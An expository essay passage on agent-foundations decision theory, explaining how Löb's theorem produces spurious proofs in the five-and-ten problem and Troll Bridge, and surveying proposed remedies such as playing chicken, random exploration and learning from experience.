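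That understanding doesn't have to be a proof that M2's theorems are true. In the same discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, a commenter who appears to be Demski says he has lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious. M1 could treat the soundness of PA as a very well supported hypothesis and build M2 if the total risk is low enough. If M2 also acts on probabilities, M1 needs a reason to expect them to be accurate, but so far the theorems of Demski and colleagues assume much of what M1 would need to know.

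## What goes wrong when an agent proves things about its own actions?

M1 needed only a proof that the action it was about to take was safe. An agent that wants the best available outcome has to compare actions, so it must also prove what would happen if it took actions that it won't take. Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, argues that this comparison creates a new difficulty. Ordinary logic counts "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false. So if PA proves that the agent won't do something, PA also proves that doing it would bring a fortune, or nothing, or any other result.

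### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) presents an agent that can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. The agent has a description of its own program and its surroundings. It searches at length for PA proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

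This looks safe because the five is worth $5 and the ten is worth $10. But let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets $0".

1. Suppose PA proves P. The agent finds a proof that the five is better, so it takes the five.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half is true as well.
4. So if PA proves P, then P is true. PA can prove this by following the agent's program.
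5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
6. The agent finds a proof that the five is better and takes the five.

PA hasn't proved anything false here. The statement "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, and more thinking won't correct it, because the proof is valid.

Löb's theorem sets no limit on proof length, but the agent's search has to end. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed.

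The tiling agents avoid the problem because they don't compare actions. An agent that only wants at least $7 needs a proof that its action will bring at least $7. If the agent takes the $5, no sound system proves that taking it brings at least $7. Fallenstein points out that the problem returns for an agent with a fallback, which takes the $10 unless it can prove that something else is better.

### Which proof does the agent find first?

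An online post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, objects that a version of this agent that looks only for P isn't maximizing anything, since its programmer has told it to look for one arbitrary statement. Demski and Garrabrant admit that their own version is lopsided too, because finding a proof can only lead it to take the five. A fairer agent would look for any proof of the form "if I do a, I get u" for each action a, and then take the action with the higher u. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the ten.

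The fairer agent's choice still depends on its search order. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies agents that test the possible payoffs of each action in turn and stop at the first one that PA proves. One such agent might test $5 first for the five and $0 first for the ten. If PA proved that this agent doesn't take the ten, PA would also prove that the ten gives $0, and the agent would settle on that payoff and take the five. If PA can describe the search order, it can prove that a proof that the agent doesn't take the ten would lead the agent to take the five. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the agent doesn't take the ten.

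An agent can check every proof correctly and still choose the worse action. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, by the programmer Vladimir Slepnev (writing as cousin_it, 2012), describes an agent that gets its proofs from a separate program and acts only on valid ones. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which Slepnev was trying to turn into a precise procedure.) The separate program looks only for a proof that the worse action is best, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The agent checks it, finds no error, and takes the worse action, receiving 5 instead of 10.

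This could happen by accident. If the better action sets off a long computation before it yields its reward, the natural proof has to trace the whole computation, which the spurious proof can skip. A program that tries shorter proofs first may then find the spurious one before the natural one.

Making the agent slightly unsure what it will do doesn't help much either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because it would then be malfunctioning. If it turns left only for this reason, it has learned nothing about what lies to the right.

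### Playing chicken

Vladimir Nesov suggested a blunt remedy, which is for the agent to do whatever it has proved that it won't do. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, calls this playing chicken with the universe. The agent follows three steps:

1. If PA proves that the agent won't do some action, do that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, find a payoff for each action that PA proves the action would bring.
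3. Do the action with the highest payoff.

The agent uses an oracle that correctly determines whether PA proves a sentence, because no finite search could show that there is no proof to find in step 1.

If PA is sound, step 1 never applies. If PA proved that the agent won't take some action, the agent would take the first such action it checked, and PA would have proved a falsehood. This also prevents the spurious proofs. PA proves that taking the ten gives $10 from the description of the surroundings alone. If it also proved that taking the ten gives $0, it would prove that the agent doesn't take the ten, which we have just ruled out. The agent therefore finds only the real payoffs and takes the ten.

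An unsound proof system can make the agent do almost anything. If the system is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, so the agent takes whichever action it checks first, whatever the payoff.

Consistency isn't enough either. Suppose the agent uses T, which is PA plus ¬Con(PA), has an oracle for T, and checks the ten before the five. T proves that T proves everything, including "the agent doesn't take the ten". So T proves that step 1 makes the agent take the ten, and therefore that the agent doesn't take the five. If PA is consistent, T has no proof that the agent doesn't take the ten. The oracle therefore reports a proof only against the five, and the agent takes the five.

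This is the closest thing so far to a reasoner that defies a proof of a negation. The agent makes the conclusion false, rather than finding a mistake in the proof or refusing to believe it. It can do this only because the conclusion is about its own behavior. Nothing it does could make 1 + 1 = 2 false or create a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture.

Benson-Tilsen proves that something like this rule is unavoidable in his model. A search order guarantees the best outcome only if it starts, for every action, with a payoff at least as high as any possible one. An action that PA had ruled out would then seem to bring the highest payoff, which would give the agent a reason to take it. He still finds the strategy unappealing, because the agent sabotages its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own program would keep the rule.

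The opposite policy, which *pitfalls with proofs* (2022) discusses, is for the agent to obey any proof that it will do X. This is worse, because PA can then prove that if there is such a proof, the agent does X. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent does X. Commenters disputed whether the theorem applies, and the reply was that a general willingness to obey such proofs is enough.

### Troll Bridge

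Playing chicken fails on a problem that Sam Eisenstat devised and that Demski (2019) explains with a story in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll underneath will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the simplest version, the reason counts as dumb if the agent's own logic, PA, is inconsistent. The agent can also take a worse route that avoids the bridge.

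| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | +10 | −10 |
| Don't cross | 0 | 0 |

Let the agent cross if it finds a PA proof that crossing gives +10, and otherwise stay off. Let D be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can reason as follows, entirely within PA:

1. Suppose PA proves D, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing gives +10.
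3. PA then proves that crossing gives both −10 and +10, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. But the agent's search succeeded, and PA can confirm that it did. So PA also proves that the agent crosses.
5. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if PA proves D, then D is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves D.

The agent now has a proof that crossing is disastrous. If PA is consistent, there is no proof that crossing gives +10, so the agent stays off a bridge that would have held.

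A commenter objected that Demski's version applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, which isn't generally valid. The order above avoids this, because line 6 no longer depends on either assumption in line 1.

None of these lines implies that PA is likely to be inconsistent. The agent's distrust of its own logic comes from line 2, the premise that only a proof of +10 could make it cross. Under the troll's rule, such a proof and the fact that the agent crosses would together establish that PA is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA proves its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Eisenstat's *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* gives the argument in this shorter form.

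It follows that PA proves that the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent, or ¬Con(PA). If the agent crosses, it gets −10, which happens only if PA is inconsistent. If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, including that crossing gives +10, so the agent crosses. This is why playing chicken doesn't help. A proof that the agent won't cross would be a proof of Con(PA), so if PA is consistent, there is no such proof and the rule never applies.

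A stronger system would help only if the troll kept testing the weaker one. An agent that used PA₁, which has Con(PA) as an axiom, could prove that crossing gives +10 if the troll tested PA, but it would have the same problem as before if the troll tested PA₁.

### Is it right to refuse?

One of Demski's readers thought the agent was perfectly sane. The reader argued that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved its own consistency, which means it is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Another wrote that the agent wants logical certainty and isn't at fault if there isn't any.

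Demski agrees that an agent that acts only on proofs should stay off the bridge, since it can't prove that the bridge is safe, but he objects to the agent's reason for staying off. The agent ought to be unsure what would happen if it crossed, yet it is certain of an explosion, as though stepping onto the bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent. Eisenstat thinks the argument reverses the causal order. The proof search causes the crossing, but line 2 is an inference from the crossing to what the search must have found.

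A spectator who knew the agent's program and saw it walk onto the bridge should infer that PA was inconsistent. But that inference is a strange way for the agent itself to decide whether to cross.

Demski compares this reasoning to that of a chess player who sees that sacrificing the queen leads to checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only bad players put their queen in danger, that a bad player would bungle the next four moves, and that the sacrifice would therefore fail. After some argument, Demski conceded that a risky-looking move can be evidence that someone is playing badly. He still thinks the reasoning is circular if the move looks bad only because the player expects to make mistakes after it.

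The argument depends more on the details of the agent than the story suggests. If the agent crosses by default when it finds no useful proof, line 2 is false and the argument fails. Demski answers that the troll could then blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses by default. The agent would again refuse to cross, but Demski admits that it would now fear crossing by default rather than an inconsistency in PA.

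### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent that weighs risks seems easily able to justify crossing. If it thought an explosion had a 1 in 1,000 chance, crossing would be worth 9.98 on average (0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10), and staying off would be worth 0.

Demski has such an agent assign probability 1 to everything PA proves and choose the action with the higher expected payoff. It calculates the expected payoff of crossing by conditioning on crossing, which requires dividing by the probability that it crosses. To avoid dividing by zero, it crosses at once if that probability is zero, a rule called playing chicken. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule.

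Suppose PA proves that crossing gives −10, and the agent crosses. The agent is certain of what PA proves, so it expects −10 from crossing and can't have crossed for the payoff. Its reason for crossing must have been that it gave crossing probability zero, so the troll blows up the bridge. Therefore, if PA proves that crossing gives −10, crossing does give −10, and the rest of the argument then follows from Löb's theorem as before.

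This agent refuses to cross because it is certain that crossing means an explosion, not because it is cautious. It would give up the chance of +10 even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001. Its refusal is much harder to defend than that of an agent that needed a proof before it could act.

Demski likens the mistake to the smoking lesion, a standard puzzle in decision theory in which a lesion causes both cancer and an urge to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. Someone who treats smoking as evidence that they have the lesion will give it up without lowering their risk of cancer. Similarly, the agent treats crossing as evidence that its own reasoning is faulty, but staying off the bridge doesn't improve that reasoning.

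These probabilities depend on logical omniscience, which a logical inductor doesn't have. Demski claims that an agent using one would still fail in the long run. Given a series of troll bridges, it might cross for a long time, collecting +10 each time, then find the Löbian proof and stop. He leaves out the derivation, which he describes as more complicated.

A reader saw a dilemma in this. If "provable" means provable in PA, a limited agent may not have found the proof and might cross anyway. If it means "provable within the agent's limits", Löb's theorem doesn't apply in its usual form. Demski replied that Critch's version of the theorem should cover the second case, given some further assumptions. This reply makes the claim plausible but doesn't prove it for logical inductors.

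### Attempts at a repair

A natural suggestion is to make the agent cross at random now and then, so it can see that the bridge holds. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats random exploration as the counterpart of playing chicken for agents that use logical inductors. Without exploration, a trader can bet that some action would turn out badly and never lose money, because the agent never takes that action.

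But crossing at random is also crossing for a dumb reason. If the troll blows up the bridge each time the agent explores, the agent learns that crossing is dangerous. Demski and Garrabrant mention a milder version of the problem, in which someone who wants to be a security guard could get away with one random theft but would never get the job if they had a policy of stealing.

A learner that doesn't reason about proofs can do better. If it starts out optimistic enough, it crosses on purpose, gets +10, and keeps crossing.

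Other proposals change what the agent counts as a consequence of an action. Garrabrant had conjectured that if PA has a short proof of "if A, then B" and no comparably short proof of "if A, then not B", then B would really happen if A were true. Eisenstat invented his problem as a counterexample. In it, PA proves that the risky action leads to the bad outcome and doesn't prove that it leads to the good one.

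Eisenstat adds that the example still works if the agent's search has a time limit. PA can then also prove that the risky action leads to the good outcome, by running the agent and showing that it never takes that action, but this proof is much longer. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed an improved conjecture, and a later update reports that Eisenstat had refuted it too. *Counterfactual Induction* builds proof length into a variant of logical induction, so that impossible situations get definite values. This makes the idea precise, but Demski expects theories based on proof length to face the Troll Bridge problem as well.

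One commenter proposed that the agent stop thinking before it reaches the Löbian proof, or erase its conclusions and go back to an earlier state. Demski doubts that the agent could know when to stop. That proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, when its other beliefs were still unreliable.

Erasing a conclusion can also backfire. A powerful predictor might leave people alone unless they work out its scheme, and then punish them if they don't do as it wants. An agent that worked out the scheme and then erased the thought would still face the punishment, but would no longer know how to avoid it.

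Demski himself prefers an agent that learns from experience what its actions lead to, a view he defended in the same discussion after writing about counterfactuals in 2021. If the agent has crossed many similar bridges safely, it should expect to cross this one safely, even if it could prove that crossing gives −10. The commenter worried that an agent willing to ignore a proof about its own situation couldn't be trusted elsewhere. Demski accepts this drawback, because any agent whose expectations always follow what it can prove will refuse to cross.

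Being willing to ignore a proof may be less of a drawback than it sounds, because such an agent need never encounter that proof. Line 2 of the argument is false for this agent, since it would cross because of its experience, and its crossing wouldn't imply that PA is inconsistent. If it crosses and gets +10, then D is false, so if PA is sound, it doesn't prove D. As with playing chicken, the agent's willingness to act against a proof prevents the proof from existing. A troll could still decide that ignoring proofs is a dumb reason to cross, but Demski thinks such a troll would just be punishing anyone who reasons differently.
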